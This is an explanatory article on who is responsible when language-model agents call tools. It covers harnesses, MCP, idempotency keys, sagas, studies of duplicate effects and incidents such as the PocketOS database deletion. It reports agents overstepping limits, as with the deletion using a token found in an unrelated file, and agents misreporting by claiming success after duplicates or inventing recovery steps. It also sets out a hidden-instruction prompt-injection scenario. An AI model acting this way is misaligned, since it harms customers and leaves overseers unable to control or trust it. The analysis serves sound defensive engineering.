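# Who is responsible when a language model calls a tool: side effects, execution boundaries and the division between application and platform

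## What happens when a language model calls a tool, and who runs the code?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can explain how to refund a customer, but it cannot move the money on its own. To let it do such things, developers connect it to tools, which are functions in other software that fetch information or change something. A tool call is a structured request from the model that names a function and its arguments. Other software then carries out the request or refuses it. A side effect is any change this causes outside the conversation, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

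A model's output usually passes through software owned by several companies before it causes a side effect. When the wrong customer gets a refund, each company can point to a part of that software that somebody else owned. Working out who should be responsible for the refund starts with establishing which program did what, and on whose machine.

As an example, an imaginary retailer sells kitchen goods online. Its website has an assistant that can look up orders in the retailer's database, issue refunds through a payment company and email customers through an email service. A software agency built the assistant. Its language model comes from a model provider, a company that developed the model and serves it over the internet through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another).

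### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that the kettle in order 7714, which cost £42, arrived cracked, and that she wants her money back.

The agency's code passes on her message along with descriptions of the three tools. Each description consists of a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's API inserts these descriptions into the system message (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) in a syntax on which it trained the model. The model therefore receives each tool as more text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind the tool, only the schema and, later, the results. If the agency writes a careless description, the model has no better information to use.

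The model then generates a response, which may contain a tool call. First comes a call to look up order 7714. Once the details have come back, the model produces a second call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "7714", "amount_gbp": 42.00 }
}
```

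At this point no money has moved, and there are only a few lines of text on the agency's server. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Prakash (2025) describes the same division in *Function calling using LLMs*, where the model fills in a data structure that describes the call and a separate program executes it.

The agency's code can check the request before acting on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict setting that makes the arguments fit the schema, so a refund call cannot arrive without an amount or with a word in place of the number. But the schema would still accept £420 instead of £42, or another customer's order number. The agency has to write the business logic that checks that the refund does not exceed the price paid and that the order belongs to the person asking. In its own refund example, OpenAI suggests going further. If the application already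 knows which order is under discussion, the tool should not take an order number from the model, and ordinary code should fill it in so that the model cannot get it wrong.

If the request passes, the agency's code calls the payment company's API with the retailer's credentials, and the payment company moves the money. The code then writes a result and sends it to the model along with the whole conversation so far:

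```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Refund of £42.00 accepted. Reference rf_9032."
}
```

The model's only information about the refund is that last line, which the agency's code wrote. If the code reports "accepted" for a refund that the payment company later rejects, the model will very likely tell the customer that her money is on its way. The code returns errors the same way, with a flag to mark them. Anthropic notes that after a request with missing or invalid arguments, its models will retry two or three times before apologising to the user. Retrying is harmless if nothing ran the first time, but if the connection to the payment company drops halfway, a retry may cause a second payment.

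After receiving the result, the model either makes another call, such as one to email the customer, or writes a closing message. Anthropic reduces the procedure to running the tool and continuing the conversation as long as the model's response stops for a tool call. An agent is a model that works in this kind of loop, choosing its own tool calls and reading the results until a task ends.

The model only proposes a call, but where the agency's code executes every well-formed call, the payment follows within milliseconds and nobody reviews it first. Newer designs shorten this gap further. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a short program that makes the calls itself, though a developer's approval rule can still pause that program at some of them. The gap is useful because a check can be placed there. Whoever runs the software at that point could have stopped the refund,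 so it matters a good deal who that is.

### The harness and the other parts of an agent

The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, passes on tool calls and returns their results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) counts it as one of four components of an agent, along with the model, the tools and the environment. The environment is where the agent runs and which files, websites or systems it can reach from there. In the retailer's case, it is the agency's server and whatever that server's network connections and credentials give access to. Anthropic argues for looking at all four components because attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

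Anthropic uses the word "harness" in two ways. Its post on trustworthy agents defines it as the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, such as a rule to flag any expense above $100. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. The difference matters when one company writes the instructions and another runs the loop, an arrangement that Anthropic now sells.

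The engineers' usage is closer to Liu's in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report. Liu defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action, and separates it from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent. Liu also wants institutions to evaluate the model and harness together, and cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, raised its score on a coding test from 48.1% to 95.1%. One benchmark result from an old model doesn't prove much about refunds, but "the model did it" is still an incomplete description of almost anything an agent does.

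### Three places where the code can run

In most tool calls, as in the kettle refund, the application runs the code. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool-use traffic involves tools that developers define themselves. Anthropic also publishes schemas for a few common tools, such as those for running shell commands or controlling a browser, and has trained its models on them, but the developer's application still executes those calls.

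For some tools, the model provider runs the code on its own servers. Anthropic does this for web search, fetching web pages and executing code that the model has written. Once the developer enables one of these tools, Anthropic's servers carry out the model's calls, and the application usually receives a record of each operation only after it has finished. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whether to allow the tool as a whole, and usually cannot refuse an individual search.

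Managed agents extend this to the entire loop. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service, still in beta, that supplies the harness, executes the tools and provides a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for the agent's work. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), customers "define the task, the tools, and the guardrails", and Anthropic runs the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a self-hosted option in which the loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while the customer's own machines execute the tools. Passwords and access tokens for outside services can be stored in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy, an intermediary program, fetches them and makes the outside call, so code written by the model never handles them. If the retailer took this route, the agency would still choose the tools and write the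 guardrails, but Anthropic's software would hold the credential and send the refund request.

A tool can also run on a server that belongs to neither the agency nor the model provider. The usual way to reach one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server accepts separate requests to list its tools and to run one of them. The application that the user deals with, called the host, opens a separate connecting component, called a client, for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation.

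If the payment company offered an MCP server, that privacy rule would mean the server received an order reference and the refund amount, £42, but nothing about a cracked kettle. The server could verify that the retailer's credentials permit refunds and that the original payment was large enough, but it could not check whether there was a reason for the refund.

The payment company moved the money in the original set-up too, but with MCP it also writes the tool's description and schema, and the list of tools may change over time. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) tells clients to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Prakash observes that a fixed list of tools limits what an assistant can do but makes it easier to secure.

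The agency can send the request to the payment company itself by running the MCP client in its own code. Or it can name the payment company's server in its request to OpenAI, which then fetches the tool list, sends the call and passes the output to the model. By default, OpenAI's API asks the developer to approve each call before any data is sent. If the developer turns these approvals off, the refund request goes from OpenAI to the payment company without passing through the agency's code. OpenAI describes remote MCP servers as third-party services and warns that it has not verified them.

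The MCP specification requires more of servers than of clients. Servers "must" validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the inputs before sending them. The Model Context Protocol documentation adds that clients should set timeouts and log tool use. In technical standards, an implementer has to meet every "must" to conform, but may set aside a "should" for good reason. The specification's best-known safety line, that there should always be a human able to deny a tool call, is a recommendation, so a host that never asks anyone for approval can still conform to the protocol.

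The label MCP identifies a message format and doesn't indicate who runs the code. An MCP server can also be a local process on the same machine as the application, and the agency might well write one for the retailer's order database.

OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023. Anthropic opened its models to developers the same year, with an API that it recalls took in text, returned text and left customers to build the harness. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the problem it addressed, which is that a model without tools suggests steps that the user then carries out by hand. The 2024 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) already defined tools and recommended that a human be able to deny calls. In 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent with its own harness, and OpenAI's servers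 began calling remote MCP servers directly (OpenAI, *New tools and features in the Responses API*). Managed Agents followed in 2026. By July 2026, when a version of MCP in which every request is self-contained was announced (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, and Anthropic had already handed the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

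### The parties, and three meanings of "responsible"

The refund assistant involves five roles.

| Role | Who fills it | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | The retailer | Whether to use an agent at all, and the refund policy |
| Application builder | The software agency | The application layer: choice of tools, permissions, business rules, user interface |
| Platform operator | The model provider | The platform layer: the service that runs the model and, with managed agents, the harness, sandbox and store of credentials |
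| Model developer | The same model provider | The model's training |
| Tool owner | The payment company, the email service and, for the order database, the retailer itself | What each tool accepts and does |

One company often fills several of the roles in the table. A retailer with its own engineers would be its own application builder, and a cloud company may operate the platform for a model that another firm trained. The customer, whose money is involved, fills none of these roles.

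Now suppose the model transposes two digits and requests the refund for order 7741. The agency's code passes the request on, and £42 goes to a different customer, who had no complaint. "Who was responsible?" can mean at least three things here, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different questions.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the effect. The model generated the wrong number, the agency's code forwarded it, and the payment company's system paid. The stranger would have received nothing without all three steps, so tracing the causes will nearly always identify several parties and will seldom settle an argument between them.

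Responsibility can also mean having had the job of preventing the error. Somebody could have compared the order with the account of the person in the conversation. If the retailer's agreement with the agency lists that check, the agency failed to do its job, even if its code forwarded the request correctly. If no document assigns the check to anyone, nobody had the job, and the parties, chiefly the retailer, prepared poorly, whatever one thinks of the model. Published frameworks include tables that assign each control to a party, which are meant to prevent such gaps.

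Responsibility can also mean legal liability. The retailer probably still owes the first customer her £42, regardless of its dealings with the agency. Whether it can recover the loss from the agency or the model provider depends on their contracts and the governing law. A party may be liable for a loss it did little to cause, or may have excluded liability in its terms even though it caused much of the loss. The model can be part of the cause but can't be liable, since it can neither hold an enforceable duty nor pay damages.

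Technical documentation switches between these meanings of "responsible" with no indication of which one is meant. When Anthropic writes that where a tool runs determines "what your application is responsible for", it means the code the developer has to write, not liability. The Model Context Protocol specification assigns responsibility to the model itself. In its shopping basket example, the server issues an identifier that later calls must repeat, and "The model is responsible for carrying `basket_id` forward". This is clear as engineering, but it does not settle who pays when the model carries forward the wrong identifier. The specification also advises servers to verify on every call that the caller has the right to use the identifier it presents. That is sound advice, but it would not have saved the retailer its £42, because the retailer's credentials cover both orders.

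## Why are some tool calls dangerous to repeat and hard to undo?

How serious a mistaken tool call is depends largely on the kind of effect it has, which the people who choose the tools can work out before any call runs. An assistant that looks up the wrong order can usually look up the right one a second later. Sending £42 to the wrong customer is harder to correct, because the retailer has to ask for the money back or charge a card again, and the customer may refuse or may have spent it.

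### Sorting tool calls by effect

A tool call either only reads information or also writes, meaning that it changes something. For a write, it matters whether anyone can reverse the change and whether people outside the system will see it before that happens. It also matters whether the write is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The table applies these tests to tools the retailer's assistant has or might plausibly get.

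| Tool call | Reads or writes | Reversible? | Idempotent? | Who notices the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Reads | Nothing changes, but a disclosure is permanent | Yes | Nobody, until the assistant passes the details on |
| Set an order's status to "returned" | Writes | Yes, by restoring the old status | Yes | The retailer's staff |
| Add a note to an order | Writes | Yes, by deleting the note | No | The retailer's staff |
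| Refund part of a payment | Writes | Only through a new charge | No, unless the payment company recognises repeats | The customer and the payment company |
| Email a customer | Writes | No | No | The customer |
| Delete a customer's account | Writes | Only from a backup | Yes | The customer, at the next login |

A tool call can be safe to repeat without being safe to try, and vice versa. Deleting an account twice does no more damage than deleting it once, but the first deletion may be permanent. Adding a note twice creates a duplicate, but any member of staff can remove it.

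A look-up can do harm even though it doesn't change the retailer's database, because the result goes to the model and can then reach a customer, another tool or a log. If the assistant tells one customer another's home address, the retailer can apologise and fix the code, but it can't undo the disclosure.

Whether a read is dangerous depends on the agent's other tools. A blog post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) discusses a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions they find in content, and they cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. A complaint sent to the retailer could therefore contain a hidden instruction to look up other people's orders and email them to the sender. The look-up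 and email tools would both work as the agency designed them. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

### What MCP servers can declare about their tools

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had a small set of annotations that a server can attach to each tool to describe these properties. The protocol's schema defines each annotation and the value a client should assume when the server supplies none.

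| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

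A tool with no annotations therefore counts as one that writes data, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. A client might skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, warn the user before running a destructive one, retry a failed call if the tool is idempotent, and check an open-world tool's output for planted instructions.

The vocabulary has no term for "irreversible". Sending an email only adds a message to an inbox, so a server could accurately mark its email tool as non-destructive. It could mark a refund tool the same way, because a refund only adds a payment. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore let both through, although they are among the calls the retailer would most want to stop.

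Annotations are also only hints. The server's operator writes them and can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a result, MCP requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust, but leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. The rule makes sense because a client may use the annotation to decide whether to ask for confirmation, and an attacker can mark a harmful tool as read-only to avoid that step.

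If the retailer trusts the payment company with its money, it can reasonably trust the company's annotations. But an annotation describes one tool in isolation and does not enforce anything. The MCP maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing. They also reported in March 2026 that many servers shipped without annotations, and that most clients treated a user's decision to install a server as sufficient evidence of trust. For a refund tool, `idempotentHint: true` is useful only if the payment company's software recognises a repeated request.

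### When the reply gets lost

Suppose a customer has paid £200 for a set of pans and one of them, worth £80, arrives dented. The assistant requests a partial refund of £80 from the payment company. The payment company sends the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agency's code reports a timeout to the model, and the model requests the refund again. The payment company would reject a refund that took the total above £200, but two refunds of £80 total only £160, so it refunds the customer a second time for the same pan.

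If replies get lost in this way in 1% of 10,000 such refunds, and the agent retries each one once without checking, 100 customers receive an extra £80 and the retailer loses £8,000. An agent that never retried would avoid that loss, but requests can also get lost before they reach the payment company. If this happens in another 1% of cases, an agent that never retries leaves 100 customers without their money. The agent sees the same timeout in all 200 cases, so it can't tell from the timeout which refunds went through.

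Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the general problem as two histories that look identical through the tool's interface, with no action that is safe after both. A better model may guess more accurately which history occurred, but it can't be right every time because it never received the information it needs. The interface can either reveal which history occurred, for instance by letting the agent look up recent refunds, or make one action safe after both, so that the agent no longer needs to know.

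### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key does the latter. It is a unique string that the client sends with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. For the £80 refund, the agency's code sends the request with a key, and the payment company pays and stores its reply under that key. If the reply gets lost, the code sends the request again with the same key, and the payment company returns the stored reply without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the payment company pays when it receives the second. The agent can therefore retry until it gets an answer.

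Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, documentation from a large payment company, shows that protection against repeated calls depends on the details of the API. In version 1, Stripe compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the parameters differ, so a model that changed £80 to £85 on the second attempt would not get a second payment through. Version 1 also replays stored server errors as well as successes, so an agent that keeps receiving an old error may conclude that it needs a new key, which would create a new refund. Version 2 tries to complete the failed work instead. Version 1 keys can also be deleted once they are 24 hours old, after which Stripe treats a reused key as new, so a refund that fails on Friday evening and that somebody retries on Monday morning may have no protection against duplication.

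The protection works only if both attempts carry the same key. If the model fills in the key as an argument to the refund tool, it may generate a new string for the second attempt, because nothing in a random string indicates that it should be reused. The payment company would then treat the attempts as two unrelated refunds. The agency's code, rather than the model, should therefore derive the key from the order before the first attempt and attach it to every attempt.

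The order number alone would not distinguish between refunds on the same order. If a second £80 pan from the set were dented, a request under the old key would return the reply from the first refund, and the assistant would tell the customer that her money was on its way when nobody had sent it. A key such as `refund-7790-item2-claim1` identifies one claim for one item. Stripe recommends random strings, which work equally well if the agency's code generates the string once and stores it with the claim.

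Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), compute the key from the call:

```
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

This is easy to add to any agent because it needs no knowledge of the business, but each ingredient can cause errors. If the retry falls into the next time bucket, or a different agent takes over the task, the key changes and the customer gets paid again. The same happens if the payload includes a free-text reason that the model words differently on the retry. Two genuine claims for the same amount within one bucket would produce the same key, so one of them would go unpaid. A record of the claim in the retailer's own system avoids all of these problems.

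### Checking before trying again

The example of the retailer losing £8,000 assumes that the agent retries without checking. A careful agent would first ask the payment company for a list of recent refunds. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much such checking helps. Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, injected twelve kinds of fault, and used a ledger to record every effect that actually took place. The study covered 25,930 runs by nine models, some of them in three commercial or open agent harnesses.

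When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the strongest models duplicated the effect in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The instructions in these runs asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models made markedly more duplicates, but the strongest did not.

The results were very different when the first request was still in transit. The agent checked, found no refund, and tried again, and then the original request went through as well. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs. That rose to 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Checking could not have helped in those runs because the agent had received an ordinary success message.

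Li also proves that no amount of checking solves the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent waits ten minutes, checks, and resends if it finds no refund. It has to resend at some point, or it would never pay customers whose requests were lost. If a request sits in a queue for eleven minutes, the agent cannot tell at ten minutes whether it is delayed or lost, so it resends, and a minute later the original refund goes through too. If the agent waited an hour instead, a request delayed for more than an hour would cause the same error. The argument fails if the tool owner guarantees a maximum processing time, but Li notes that few APIs document one.

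Keys worked much better. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate across the experiment fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining duplicate, the agent either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. When added software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs achieved every effect exactly once. This is good evidence for having ordinary code handle the key, though a simulation can't show how often real payment requests arrive late. The choice of harness made little difference, except that automatic retries hidden from the model cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%.

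In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The retailer would probably either discover its £8,000 loss in its accounts or never notice it.

### Compensating actions and sagas

Once a duplicate refund has gone out, the retailer can't undo it and can only offset it with a compensating action, such as a charge that recovers the money. The idea of compensating for an earlier action comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail, and while it runs it holds resources that other users may be waiting for. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long-running transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each step becomes final on its own, and the system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already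 run.

An agent's task resembles a saga. In the case of the dented pan, the assistant marks the item as returned, refunds £80 and emails the customer. If the refund fails, the agency's code can set the item back to "delivered". If the refund succeeds and staff then find that the claim was fraudulent, the compensating action is a new charge of £80, which the customer's bank may decline. No action fully compensates for the email, because a second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have relied on it.

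A drawback of a saga is that other people can see and use the result of each step before the whole has finished. For example, a customer who sees £80 in her account may spend it that afternoon. A compensating charge is also a tool call, and its reply can get lost, so it needs its own key. Li counts a duplicate as a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". This is the right way to count for a customer whose account went overdrawn before the refund.

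In a saga, the steps that software can reverse should come first and the email last, once the outcome of the others is certain. Somebody also has to write the compensating action for each step in advance. The payment company can provide a way to cancel the refund or charge the customer again, but it doesn't know that cancelling the refund should also change the pan's status in the retailer's database.

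### Holding effects back until the end

It is better to avoid needing compensation, and one way to do so is to delay irreversible steps. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. It sits where the harness passes on tool calls. When the agent changes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy that only the agent can see. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon holds the action in an outbox.

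Cordon records which results went into which later steps. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for a staff channel. Each step is normal, so a separate check on each call would approve all three. The danger is visible only in the chain that leads from the secret to the message. Cordon keeps that chain even if the summary no longer contains the exact text of the key.

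At the end of the task, Cordon checks the chain and the pending actions against the user's intent, the authority given to the agent and the system's policy. It makes the work final only if the task passes this check, every outside effect is still in the outbox and the local changes can still be rolled back. Otherwise, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, built by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as disguised leaks of secrets and mass deletions. All runs used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside a commercial agent. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 only after the effect had happened and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, a routine-looking helper command secretly added a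 line to a file that controls remote logins. The adapters could check only a setup note and the command, whereas Cordon could check the changed file in its shadow copy.

Cordon's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its designers wrote the tasks around the weakness they meant to fix. They also compared it with imitations of existing defences rather than the defences themselves. All 45 tasks were risky, so they could not measure how often Cordon would block legitimate work. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other), which is reassuring but limited evidence.

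Having a person approve every flagged action slowed tasks moderately, from an average of 25.55 seconds to 31.35, with 45 approvals over the 45 tasks. When the system rejected risky actions outright, tasks got slightly shorter, mainly because it stopped unsafe runs early. In a separate test with five scripted failures, each run three times, Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to undo the local changes, and the work could resume in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, left stray files behind, and the work could not resume in any trial.

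Cordon can roll back only the changes it has held in the shadow copy. Chen and colleagues say that once an outside effect has left the outbox, the system can record it and help with compensation but can't take it back. It also can't inspect the inner workings of plugins that hide what they do. Refunds are a further difficulty because the payment company doesn't respond while the request waits in the outbox. If the assistant needs the refund's reference number for its email, the payment has to become final before the assistant can write the email.

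### Changing what the tool guarantees

Cordon leaves the tools as they are and adds a layer in front of them. Wang tested what happens when the tools themselves offer more guarantees. Wang calls a tool callable if an agent can put together a valid request, and operable if its interface also gives the agent what it needs to continue safely when something goes wrong. To measure the difference, Wang changed only the interface's guarantees within each comparison and kept the task, underlying service, injected fault and model the same.

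Wang first used a scripted agent with no language model to confirm that the faults and measurements worked, then repeated the main safety tests on SQLite, a real database, and finally ran the whole benchmark with three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. To simulate the lost reply, the test software let the service commit the effect and generate a response, then dropped the response.

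| Guarantee added to the interface | Fault | Average result over three models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a repeated effect | Reply lost after the effect | Duplicate effects down 56.9 percentage points |
| Rejects writes based on outdated information or permissions | Data or permissions changed after the agent looked | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| Lets the agent resume a known operation | Connection interrupted | Recovery up 100 points |
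| Stores progress outside the running program | Program's memory lost | Recovery up 100 points |
| Provides evidence of the actual outcome | False report of success or failure | Wrong final claims down 27.8 points |
| Loads tool descriptions only when needed | None | About 4,013 fewer tokens (units of text) for the model to read |

The reduction in duplicates was measured across 72 matched pairs of runs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 37.5 to 76.4 points, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. In the SQLite test, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, while the stronger ones led to none. The two 100-point results follow almost automatically from the test's design, because an agent with no way to resume an operation can't resume it.

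Rejecting outdated writes deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose an employee refunds the pan by hand while the assistant is still talking to the customer. A tool that accepts the instruction "refund this item only if nobody has refunded it since I looked" would refuse the assistant's request, and Wang rightly scores that refusal as a success. An idempotency key would not prevent the second refund, because the two refunds would carry different keys.

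Stronger models needed some of these guarantees less. Evidence of the outcome reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about claiming success. The protection against duplicates also helped GPT less than the others. This fits Li's finding that the best models check before they retry. Both studies inject faults on purpose, so neither estimates how often they occur in practice. A retailer therefore can't predict its savings by multiplying 56.9 points by its number of refunds.

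### Who can supply the protection

Only the payment company can guarantee that two identical requests lead to one payment. The agency's code can keep a list of refunds and avoid sending a second request, but it can't control a request that is stuck in a queue or that the network delivers twice. Li tested an idealised version of such code, which could even detect requests still in transit, and it got every effect right in only 87% of runs when some tools accepted no keys. Undoing a payment is also possible only if the payment company offers an operation for it.

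The payment company can't tell whether a second £80 is a mistake or compensation for another dented pan. The agency and the retailer know which requests belong to the same claim, and which email and stock record go with them. Shopify's *Idempotent requests*, documentation from a company that hosts online shops, leaves it to the customer's app to generate the key, as Stripe does. If the payment company accepts keys and the agency's code doesn't send them, the agency's omission caused the £8,000 bill, however the contracts later divide it.

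The division is less clear when the model provider's servers send the call. If OpenAI's servers contact the payment company's MCP server directly, with approvals turned off, the agency's code can't attach a key. The model has to supply it as an argument, and the agency can only put the right key in the conversation and hope the model copies it. To be sure of the key, the agency would have to run its own server between OpenAI's and the payment company's, or handle refunds another way.

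If the payment company accepts no keys and guarantees no maximum processing time, the agency cannot make retries safe by improving its code. The retailer must then choose between paying some customers twice, leaving some unpaid, and having an employee settle each unclear case with the payment company. It could also change payment companies, which is easiest before the assistant goes live.

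## What has gone wrong, and whom did the parties blame?

The agent failures that have drawn the most attention are deletions, which can stop a business from working. Others are intrusions. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Failures such as duplicate refunds can stay out of public view because a company can settle them privately. In the best-documented cases, the companies involved agree on most of the facts but disagree about who was at fault.

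### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

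A single request to Railway's API, containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, deleted the volume within nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold PocketOS's production database, the live data its customers depended on.

Railway's API accepted the request because it came with a valid token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

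After the token check, nothing else prevented the deletion. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the API deleted it immediately. The volume's backups were lost too, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

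Crane blamed two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they had not stopped this one. He considered Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected every customer: its API required no confirmation, its tokens were too powerful, and it kept backups in the same volume as the data. He left the question of the model's responsibility for later.

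Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A few days later he told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old endpoint that lacked delayed deletion (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The phrase attributes the agent to the customer, but Cooper conceded in the same statement that the endpoint was Railway's and that Railway had since patched it. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made any such statement.

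The two companies also disagreed about tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, and that a project token could cover just one environment. He admitted that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss, but Crane was right about operations, since none of the ordinary tokens on Railway's list is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

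Railway restored the data on the Sunday. Cooper said that his team did so within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, using backups that Railway keeps for disasters. Some early headlines were wrong about the backups, because the API call had only made the ordinary ones look unavailable and Railway had separate copies. Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions made through the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

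An earlier case suggests that a rogue AI was not the only cause of the PocketOS loss. On 13 April, eleven days before that deletion, another Railway customer with two conflicting volumes used the same API command to remove one, and chose the one with the production data. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) describes doing this personally and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and quoted documentation that warned of permanent deletion. The bypass was therefore a known property of the API, and a person could lose data through it as well as an agent.

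### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It generated a reply that listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless asked, and included a statement that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and much of the press coverage led with it.

The model's list of broken rules is not evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model explains its actions by generating words that fit the conversation so far, as it does for any other answer. The conversation already contained the deletion and the rules, so a list of broken rules was a likely answer whatever had gone wrong. The model might have ignored the rules or misjudged whether they applied, or they might no longer have been in its context.

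These possibilities call for different fixes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context when the harness shortened a long session. A better model might help in the first group, but it can't follow an instruction it no longer receives. The study also found that agents gave false accounts in 11% of the reports that recorded a reaction, for example by inventing recovery steps. The request that reached Railway is therefore much better evidence than the agent's account, and Crane and Railway published the same request.

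### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let Kiro make certain changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

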